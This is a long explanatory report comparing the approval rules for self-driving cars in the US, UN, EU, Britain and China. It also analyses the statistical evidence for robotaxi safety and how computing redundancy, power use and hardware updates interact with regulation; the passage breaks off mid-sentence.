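A car that meets every federal standard may still need a state's permission to drive itself. States cannot set their own standards for equipment that federal rules cover, but they control registration, insurance, traffic law and taxi services. With no federal standard for automated driving, states have written their own rules for it, which vary from state to state.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may operate cars with no driver on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. Zoox has the federal exemption but still needs permits from both agencies before it can sell rides in San Francisco, InsideEVs reports. When NHTSA announced the exemption, Zoox expected to begin charging passengers in Las Vegas a month later.

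A state can control whether self-driving cars may operate, and where and when. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business about a year later. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Texas once required very little of driverless car companies, but in 2026 it began requiring state authorisation for driverless commercial services.

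Different rules in each state add costs for lawyers, reports and local tests. NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork. If one state refuses a company permission, the company can't operate there but can still expand elsewhere, and American fleets already operate in 14 cities. The patchwork would be a much bigger problem for private cars, because their owners expect to cross state borders without having to take over the driving.

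### The United Nations regulation

Many countries outside North America and China base their vehicle rules on regulations that governments agree on at a United Nations forum in Geneva. Under the forum's *1958 Agreement*, one country's authority can approve a vehicle or system, and other countries that apply the same regulation can accept that approval, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the process in every market (GlobalAutoRegs).

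The forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a design before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries with other systems, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making.

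Under the rules described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety from design to retirement. It must also provide results from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. The automated driving system has to drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars, report on how they perform, and record data that investigators can use.

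These rules rely more on such evidence than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to a Japanese official quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Companies can therefore build very different systems, but they may find it hard to predict what an authority will accept. Under American law, however, NHTSA would have to turn a requirement for competent driving into objective tests before adding it to an FMVSS.

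Two authorities could reach different decisions on the same evidence. Officials are writing guidance to make authorities' judgments more consistent, and a draft was due for review in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Britain's representative has said that the regulation's expertise requirements apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to the authorities that accept it. A company might therefore seek approval from the authority it expects to be easiest to convince.

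A separate UN regulation, No. 156, covers software updates. The authority audits the manufacturer's process for developing, recording and installing them. The manufacturer can then release minor changes without further approval, but not updates that affect something the authority approved. Retraining the network that drives the car would probably need approval, while changing the map display probably would not.

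Regulation 185 sets no cap on the number of cars. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says January 2027. The later date is more likely for Regulation 185, because countries in the 1958 Agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation.

The same meeting changed about 90 existing UN regulations to clarify how they apply to self-driving vehicles, including ones without a driver's controls. NHTSA is making similar changes one standard at a time. An approved vehicle must still obey traffic law, so a country that requires every car to have a driver would also have to change that law to allow driverless ones.

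### The European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. A national authority, or a testing organisation working for it, assesses the automated driving system, and the resulting approval is valid throughout the EU. The rules cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves.

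The manufacturer has to describe how its system works and what the system does when something fails. The manufacturer also tests the system in ordinary traffic situations, in rare and dangerous ones, and with faulty equipment. A car might, for instance, have to handle a junction in normal conditions, then with low sun shining into its cameras, and then with one camera broken. The authority checks the manufacturer's tests and simulations and can run its own tests.

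The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service and conditions, so a system only has to match human drivers. But the manufacturer has to show this before sale, whereas an American company selling a car with normal controls does not have to show it to NHTSA.

Each approved version of the driving software has an identification number, so authorities can tell which software a car is running. If the manufacturer changes the approved software, it may need to have the approval extended. It must also report on the system's safety in use.

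The cap is 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type across the EU, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. Europeans buy about 11 million new cars a year, so one type at its limit would account for about one in 7,000. If each car lasted five years, the fleet of that type would stop growing at 7,500, less than twice the number Waymo runs today. A company can have more than one type, but they have to differ in an essential feature or in the design of the ADS.

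A UK Government memorandum concluded that the EU rules would not cover mass-produced vehicles for everyday driving. The European Commission saw the limit on vehicle numbers as temporary. Slides from its industry department, DG GROW, describe small numbers as a first step that would provide evidence about how the systems perform. The 2022 regulation set July 2024 as the target for rules allowing unlimited numbers.

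The Commission has removed the limit only for cars that park themselves, a change that took effect on March 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Starting with self-parking makes sense because a car moving slowly through a car park can usually stop before it hurts anyone. However, the change doesn't help a taxi company that wants to expand across a city.

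Another rule would make private self-driving cars much less useful. The 2022 text allows a car with a driver's seat to switch between human and fully automated driving only while stationary. The owner could not drive onto a motorway and then hand over control to the car at 100 kilometres an hour. The rule avoids the danger of a person taking over at speed without having watched the road, but on many trips the owner would have to find somewhere to stop.

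The EU also limits what remote staff can do. They may help the car choose a route or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stopped, but they may not drive it. After an emergency stop, they can ask the car to move itself to a safer place at up to 6 kilometres an hour. If the car is too damaged to move itself, the operator must send someone to fetch it.

Vehicles with EU approval must still comply with national traffic law. Germany, for example, allows driverless vehicles only in operating areas that the responsible state authority has approved. A company could therefore have an approved car and stay under the cap but still lack permission to operate in a particular city.

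### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the transport secretary responsible for authorising self-driving vehicles. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government has to set out safety principles that aim for the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", or better. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk.

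The Act requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A person using an authorised system correctly does not commit an offence if the car breaks a speed limit, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance.

The responsible company must ensure its vehicles still meet the conditions of their authorisation after an update. The government can demand information, change the conditions, or suspend the authorisation. The Act does not cap the number of vehicles. For taxi-like services, a company needs a permit and the consent of the local licensing authority, so a city can refuse consent even if the government has approved the car.

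The Act needs detailed regulations to take full effect, and the government planned to have the complete system in place in the second half of 2027. The government brought forward permits for small passenger services, with pilots due to start in spring 2026. Until the full rules apply, the main limit on private self-driving cars in Britain is that no company can obtain full authorisation, however good its software.

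### China

In China, companies need the industry ministry's approval to sell a vehicle model and a city government's approval to run robotaxis on its streets. A company typically starts with a safety driver on board, then tests without one, and begins charging passengers when the city is satisfied with the results. Cities authorise particular vehicles for particular areas, so a permit can cap the size of a fleet even though China has no national limit like the American or European ones.

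Because Chinese fleets need permission to operate, the government can stop them quickly, though this requirement has not kept them small. Companies could not end the suspension that followed the Wuhan failures by spending more on their cars, and even those in cities far from Wuhan could not expand while it lasted.

China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will build on the UN rules but add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that drafting was complete by late June 2026 and the standard was going through approval. The standard includes set test situations and rules for training users not to trust the system too much.

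Fixed test situations would give companies a clearer target than the UN's broader demand for evidence. They could make it easier to sell one model across China, but cities would probably still control local taxi services. The industry ministry requires carmakers to register over-the-air updates, and since 2022 carmakers have needed its approval for any that affect driving at Level 3 or above. A Chinese company therefore cannot always correct its driving software as quickly as Waymo can.

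### Which rules cap the number of cars?

Most of these rules add costs for a company that can prove its cars are safe. Strict caps apply to cars without normal controls in the US and to most fully automated vehicles in the EU. Elsewhere, the main hard limit is an authority's power to refuse or withdraw permission.

| Rule | Hard limit or cost limit? | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| US self-certification, car with normal controls | Cost limit | The maker pays for tests and recalls, and there is no cap |
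| US standards on pedals and mirrors | Cost limit if the maker fits them | Without them, the maker may need an exemption |
| Part 555 exemption | Hard limit | 2,500 vehicles a year, on the ground Zoox used |
| NHTSA's conditions for Zoox | Mostly cost limits | Remote staff and reports add cost, while a suspension would stop the cars |
| US state permits | Cost limit once granted | A refusal is a hard limit within that state |
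| UN Regulation 185 | Cost limit if the maker can supply the evidence | No cap on numbers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, except self-parking | Hard limit | 1,500 registrations a year for each type |
| EU rule on changing drivers | Hard limit on one use | A private car cannot switch while moving |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Hard limit until the full system starts | Afterwards mainly a cost limit, unless an authority refuses |
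| Chinese city permits | Hard limit where a city restricts numbers or areas | The government can also suspend services |
| China's planned national standard | Cost limit for systems that can pass | More testing, but clearer requirements |

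## What evidence would show that a self-driving car is safe enough?

Deaths are so rare per mile that even the largest self-driving fleet has barely driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Evidence about injuries builds up much faster. By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and it reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A company launching its first car has no such record and must rely on tests, simulation and a written argument that the car is safe.

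### The rule of three

A fleet that has driven n miles without a death may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is

e^(−rn)

Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so

r = 3/n

Under the "rule of three", for example, no deaths in 300 million miles is consistent with a true rate of up to 1 death per 100 million miles.

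Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied an equivalent formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety" reports that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's 4,000 cars, at about 170 miles a day each, would take about 13 months.

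The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because each death increases the distance needed to show that the fleet's rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one death over 275 million miles, and even a fleet twice as safe would have a 78 per cent chance.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
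| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Small safety improvements are much harder to prove than large ones. Kalra and Paddock found that if self-driving cars cut the death rate by 20 per cent, a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving it was safer. For a 5 per cent cut, it would need 215 billion miles. But if the cars cut the death rate by 80 per cent, a fleet would have an 87 per cent chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to prove it was safer.

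A company could try to collect the miles before launch with test drivers on board. At $30 an hour and 25 miles an hour, their wages would come to $330 million for 275 million miles and about $13 billion for 11 billion miles. The drivers would also prevent some of the crashes the company was trying to count, so its engineers would have to judge what the car would have done alone. A rule requiring statistical proof of a lower death rate before launch would therefore stop most companies, and perhaps all of them.

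The RAND calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the car except how far it has driven. A safety researcher in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, considers this unrealistic, since no company would build such a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a car's death rate is a fifth of that of human drivers, and think that it is otherwise twice that of human drivers. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be 98 per cent sure that the car has the lower rate. If they start out only 50 per cent sure, they reach 88 per cent. The result therefore still depends heavily on the quality of the evidence from before launch.

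### Waymo's crash record

Waymo bases its comparison on 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes from the reports NHTSA has required since 2021, regardless of who was at fault.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, and excludes freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the roughly 32 per cent that people never report to the police.

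| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact. They therefore include only random variation in the counts, and an error in the benchmark could matter more.

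Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end collisions, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. There were 88 of these, compared with 169 expected.

Results for a single city can look more certain than they are. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but when it first included the city, human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.2 such crashes over the same distance (Waymo, June 2026). A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance of having no serious crashes.

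Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge its death rate, so it doesn't report deaths separately. It may soon have enough, since its 271 million miles nearly match the RAND minimum. The human death rate on city streets may also be higher than the national average, which would reduce the number of miles needed for a comparison.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It used crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years, again not counting freeways.

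Self-driving companies had to report even a scraped bumper, while human drivers often don't report serious damage. To make the two sets of crash reports comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22 per cent of the crashes were, or might be, serious enough. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

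Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68 per cent fewer (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (interval 68 to 89). The reduction in all crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on two crashes.

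IIHS and Waymo reach closely matching results on injuries from very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS counts 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher because it adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the busiest districts, whereas IIHS averages the whole urban area. IIHS also leaves out many of the minor injuries that Waymo includes, which lowers its rates for both Waymo and human drivers. A harsh test compares Waymo's own higher count of its injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, with the lower IIHS figure for human drivers across all four cities, 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower.

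The study found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. That is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles at the rate IIHS measured, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote much of the research behind the company's safety claims, as Gizmodo pointed out, citing Zipper's (2026) Bloomberg feature, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*. Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, one commentator agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton." IIHS has since done an outside analysis, but it had to get the mileage from Waymo, so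 an error there would affect both its study and Waymo's own research.

Critics also object to the benchmark, which includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Waymo replies that these people are on the road and that its cars replace average driving. Teoh and colleagues consider comparisons with average and good drivers equally legitimate, but for different questions. If removing the worst drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's would still be 64 per cent lower. Waymo also cites its study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims across 25 million miles, which found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in recent car models. Newer vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

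Professional drivers may be a fairer comparison for a self-driving taxi. A 2026 report by the group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the second finding. One of the three crashes behind it was a collision with a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that one can change the result substantially, and a count of three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to about three times it.

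Waymo's record could also look better because its cars drive on easier roads. Gizmodo notes that about a quarter of human driving takes place on freeways, which Waymo hardly used until November 2025. Both studies leave freeways out of the human figures, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but the results don't cover freeway driving. Differences in speed could still bias it. In the IIHS data, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not correct for this. Waymo's cities also have almost no snow.

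Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the difference in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags were also 82 per cent rarer.

None of this evidence applies to other companies. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, but it never published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. This can show that one kind of crash is unusually common for self-driving cars, but not whether they crash more or less often. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats crash reports alone as weaker evidence than studies that also count miles. Axios'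 *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for judging the companies' claims.

### Scenario tests and simulation

A scenario test puts a car in a defined situation and checks what it does. A tester might send a dummy cyclist across the car's path at 15 kilometres an hour from behind a parked van, then repeat the run at other speeds and distances. An afternoon of testing can cover dangerous situations that a car would meet once in years of driving, but only those that somebody has thought of.

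*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial of how an outside body could test self-driving systems. The researchers ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. One part of the assessment checked for 14 driving skills, and the system had six. The other part estimated that it would crash once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed dangerous situations that the researchers had not known about. Such a test can fail a bad system quickly, but it is less clear that it could distinguish a system slightly safer than human drivers from one slightly more dangerous.

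Simulation allows far more runs. Engineers take a recorded journey, rebuild the road and traffic in software, and let the driving system respond. They then vary the scene, for example by making the cyclist faster or the road wet. To estimate a crash rate without simulating billions of uneventful miles, they can make rare events more frequent and then adjust the results to match real roads. If a dangerous swerve happens once in 100,000 miles on real roads and once in 100 miles in the simulator, each simulated crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

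These estimates are only as accurate as the simulator, so engineers have to validate it. They use it to predict the outcome of a test, run the test on a track, and compare the results. If the simulator predicts that a car will stop 3 metres short of a dummy, but the real car stops only 1.8 metres short, the simulator may be modelling the brakes, the tyres or the delay in perception incorrectly. Its other results for hard braking are suspect until engineers find the error. Human behaviour is harder to validate. If simulated drivers always gave way, an aggressive car would look as safe as a timid one.

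Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show how they affect the rate of road deaths, so the company has used simulation to study fatal crashes. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because human drivers had caused all of these crashes, the simulation could not reveal new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause.

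### Three standards and the safety case

ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems in cars, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a computer that crashes. Engineers list what could go wrong, then rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and whether a driver could keep control. The worst combination gets the strictest grade, D, for which the standard suggests no more than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The aviation limit for catastrophic failures is ten times lower. A driverless car has no driver who could regain control, so more of its hazards get strict grades and need redundancy.

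A car can also cause a fatal crash when every part works as designed. The cameras worked in the Tesla whose system mistook a truck for open sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which come from the limits of the design or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that trigger these hazards, such as low sun or an unusual trailer, and test the car in them. They then either improve the car or keep it out of those conditions. They also have to search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about and estimate how many remain. This is the hardest part when the car uses a neural network, because nobody can list in advance everything the network might misread.

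UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving products first published in 2020, asks the company to put all its evidence into a safety case. This is a structured argument that starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence:

- **Claim:** the car is acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix.
- **Smaller claim:** it gives cyclists enough room, including at night.
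- **Evidence:** track tests, validated simulations and records of close passes on the road.
- **Possible flaw:** the tests used only bicycles with lights.

The company has to address a flaw in its safety case by adding evidence or restricting the car's use, and an independent assessor checks the argument. UL 4600 lists subjects the safety case must cover but sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could follow it faithfully and accept different levels of risk.

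Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its software is ready, then checks that decision against the crash record. The company distinguishes between showing that its cars are safer than human drivers, which is possible with the crash record, and showing that they are "safe enough", which is partly a judgment about which risks people should have to accept. A fleet with 82 per cent fewer injuries could still drive past stopped school buses, and many people would find that unacceptable. Koopman, a safety engineer who helped write UL 4600, thinks Waymo overstates its claims and that nobody will know the net effect at scale for years. Meanwhile, he expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident.

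### Evidence after an update

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. In June 2026 it installed new software on all its driverless cars as part of a recall, finishing on June 29, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The crash count ends on June 30, so at most two weeks of it could involve that version. Waymo defends pooling the versions on the grounds that smaller samples have less statistical power and that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking. Recent software also accounts for a large share of the total because the fleet has grown fast.

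A regulator could treat each software release as a new product and restart the count of miles driven. With 4,000 cars, Waymo would need to drive 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which would take three weeks, to show that a release had a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. To show that the release was no worse than Waymo's own record, it would need to drive another 271 million miles without such a crash. That would take more than a year, and the company would have replaced the software several times by then.

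The alternative, which a 2025 study for North Carolina's transport department recommends, is to test each release beforehand and then monitor the fleet continuously. Monitoring detects common problems well. In 15 days Waymo drives about 10 million miles and would normally have about seven injury crashes. An alarm set at 12 injury crashes would go off by chance for about one release in 25, and would catch a doubling of the injury rate about two times in three. Such an alarm would be almost useless for detecting a rise in deaths.

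A company can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first, but it then collects safety evidence more slowly. Forty cars would take four years to drive 10 million miles. The company therefore has to track warning signs that occur more often than crashes, such as hard braking, near misses and traffic violations, and show that they predict crashes. It also has to repeat its simulations, including the situations that earlier versions handled, in case retraining has made the software worse at them.

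American regulators can't yet monitor fleets this way. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that current data are not good enough to track a large expansion. IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 overlapping reports to 977 incidents and read the descriptions one by one, which they say is unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to keep one clearly coded record for each crash. A regulator could then compare companies and notice a change within weeks. This would require little extra work from operators, whose cars already record every mile.

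## How do computing, batteries and approval rules affect one another?

Safety requirements lead robotaxi companies to fit backup computers, which use more electricity and leave less of the battery for driving. The cost is modest for a taxi, at about $2,600 a year for a 1-kilowatt self-driving system, on the assumptions below. A year's wait for approval could cost an American operator up to $117,000 in fares for each car already built. If the wait delays the car's working life without shortening it, the loss is closer to $12,000, and the electricity can matter just as much.

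### Does the backup have to run at full load?

If the main computer in a Level 4 car fails, the backup must at least stop the car safely. If each computer failed once in 20,000 hours, Waymo's 4,000 cars, each running 20 hours a day, would have four main-computer failures a day. If the backup takes a minute to stop the car, the chance that it also fails in that minute is one in 1.2 million. A car would therefore lose both computers once in 24 billion hours, provided that nothing disables both at once.

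The backup in this example doesn't have to finish the trip. Waymo (2016) described a second computer that only monitored the main one and, if necessary, pulled the car over or stopped it. Waymo says the Jaguar taxis also have a second computer that runs constantly and is designed to bring the car to a safe stop. In the design Waymo presented in August 2026, by contrast, both computers run full workloads.

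A full second computer could account for about a third of the system's electricity use. The hypothetical robotaxi in the section on power draw has two 350-watt computers and draws 970 watts in mild weather. Replacing one of them with a 50-watt backup would save about 320 watts, including conversion losses. This saving is inferred from hardware ratings. Waymo's second computer may also do useful work in normal driving, since the company says the two operate as one unit.

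How powerful the backup needs to be depends on what the car must do after a failure. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish between a car that must keep driving with reduced abilities and one that only has to stop. Even stopping requires some perception. To pull over to the right, for instance, a car must see what is beside and behind it on that side, so a backup connected only to the front cameras would not be enough. On a freeway, the car may also have to drive some distance to reach a safe place to stop, which favours a more powerful backup.

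Ferreira and Fallahi tested their method on a hypothetical car. They first rejected every design that failed their safety requirements, then compared the costs of the rest. Removing parts achieved little, but moving or combining functions produced more designs that passed. The best design cut lifetime costs by 5.55 per cent. Because the inputs were also invented, this figure is weak evidence of how much a real company could save.

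Aircraft such as the Boeing 777 use three full channels and compare their outputs. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) calls this too expensive for cars, though it gives no cost data, and proposes two simpler backups. One uses fewer sensors and simpler software to steer the car to safety, while the other uses no sensors and only stops the car.

Another option is to take computing power from less important tasks. When a computer fails, the car could shut down its passenger entertainment, for example, and use that hardware to start a backup copy of the driving software. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) finds that this can greatly reduce the cost of redundancy if the less important functions are allowed to be less reliable. But the backup copy has to start quickly, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels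 28 metres for every second of delay.

Approval rules require a safe response to failures but not necessarily two full computers. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, the authority simulates a fault in any individual unit and checks how the car reacts. The manufacturer may rely on a separate backup system or on part of the original system continuing to work. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a description of how the car will come to a controlled stop, away from traffic where practicable. The rules therefore leave companies some room to save electricity by using a smaller backup, if they can show that it is safe.

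### Cars last longer than their computers stay current

A private car is likely to outlast several generations of driving software. Sudhakar and colleagues put the average life of a car at 10 to 20 years and considered scenarios in which the computing workload doubles every three, five or ten years. The table shows how much more work the car's original computer would then have to do.

| Workload doubles every | After 5 years | After 12 years | After 20 years |
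|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.2 times | 16 times | 102 times |
| 5 years | 2 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 10 years | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 4 times |

A robotaxi that drives 170 miles a day covers about 310,000 miles in five years, so its operator may replace the whole car before the computer becomes too slow, but a private owner probably won't. Tesla's HW3 is a documented case of a computer becoming too slow while the car is still in use. The growth rates in the table are only scenarios, and more efficient software could slow the growth in computing needs.

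The computer's design is also several years old by the time a customer buys the car. Arm, which designs processors that other companies build into their chips, says that hardware traditionally becomes available around two years after it delivers a design. Engineers can now start writing software earlier by simulating the chip, but the chip still has to pass qualification. The standard car-industry process, AEC-Q, involves three production lots and extensive reliability testing, according to Electronic Design's *Designing for Automotive*. One of the usual tests runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Making the lots and completing the other tests takes longer, so a reasonable guess for the whole qualification process is several months to a year.

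Suppose Arm delivers a processor design in 2027, the first chips arrive in 2029, and the first cars go on sale in 2030. If the carmaker sells the model for five years and each car lasts 12, the last cars will leave the road in 2047. Nobody can predict that far ahead which chip the software will need. After an industry panel in June 2025, Arm wrote, "We can't even predict what's happening six months ahead in AI!"

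A carmaker can leave room for future computing needs by installing a larger computer than the car needs now, but the extra capacity costs money and can use electricity from the first day. A specialised chip saves energy because its designers know in advance what work it will do. But Sudhakar and colleagues point out that a long-lived car also needs hardware general enough to run later neural networks. The most efficient chip for today's network could therefore become obsolete sooner than a more general one.

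A car's computer can be upgraded later only if the car can power and cool the new one. At its estimated maximum of 800 watts, Tesla's AI5 would draw five times the rated power of the AI4 and give off five times as much heat. A lower-power version might fit, but it would be slower. Qorvo's *Automotive Quality Standards 101* notes that manufacturers typically have to ensure a supply of each car component for 10 years, but these spare parts only let a garage replace a broken computer with one of the same generation and speed.

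### Changing an approved computer

In the United States, a company whose cars have normal controls can install a more efficient computer without federal approval. California requires an amended permit for listed changes, such as a new vehicle model, a new type of road or an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed. A new computer is not listed, so a company can apparently install one in an approved model without applying again.

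If the company puts the computer in a new car model, it must submit an updated safety case and test the car for 25,000 miles on public roads. Ten cars each driving 170 miles a day would finish in 15 days. The California DMV then has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections, so the review could take much longer than the driving.

European rules give the authority more control over hardware. The approval file lists the car's control units and sensors, and *General provisions on amendments of EU type-approvals* (2018) requires the manufacturer to report any change to the recorded details. The authority then decides whether to amend the approval or require a new one. *Revisions and extensions of EU type-approvals* says the authority issues a "revision", without repeat tests, if the car still clearly meets the rules. Larger changes need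 an "extension", which can involve new tests. Changes to the sensors always need further assessment.

A company has to test a new chip itself, whatever the law requires, because the same network can behave differently on different hardware. XPeng's engineers, for example, found that switching to 16-bit numbers badly distorted their model's output. A faster chip also changes the timing of each decision.

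A short delay to a more efficient chip costs little. If a new computer would cut a robotaxi's power draw from 1 kilowatt to 500 watts but approval takes six months, the operator loses about $660 per car, using the costs worked out below. A longer delay would do more harm. If a company had to keep the same hardware throughout a three-year approval process, its computer would be about half as efficient as the newest one at launch, assuming efficiency keeps doubling every 2.8 years. This is an inference, since no car regulator imposes such a hardware freeze. The delay would matter most if the old chip couldn't run software good enough to win approval.

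### Lighter cars and driver's controls

The most efficient robotaxis are also the most likely to conflict with rules written for human drivers. On a 170-mile shift, Tesla's Cybercab uses about 35 kWh less for driving than Waymo's Ojai van. That difference is more than a 1-kilowatt self-driving system uses in 20 hours. But the Cybercab has no pedals or mirrors, and the California DMV requires a car without manual controls to meet every applicable federal standard or have a federal exemption. A federal dispute about pedals can therefore keep such a car out of California as well.

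Leaving out the controls saves very little energy in itself. If they weigh 15 kilograms, carrying them uses about 0.2 kWh over a shift. The mirrors also add a few per cent to drag. The Cybercab is efficient mainly because it is small, light and streamlined, and a car with a steering wheel could be too. The rules on controls make such a car slightly worse and more expensive, but they don't prevent a company from building one.

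Limits on where a car may drive also affect its energy use. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists fleet size, location, speed and weather among the restrictions the department can impose for safety. Consider a 20-kilometre trip by a car with a 1-kilowatt system, using the driving figures from the range section:

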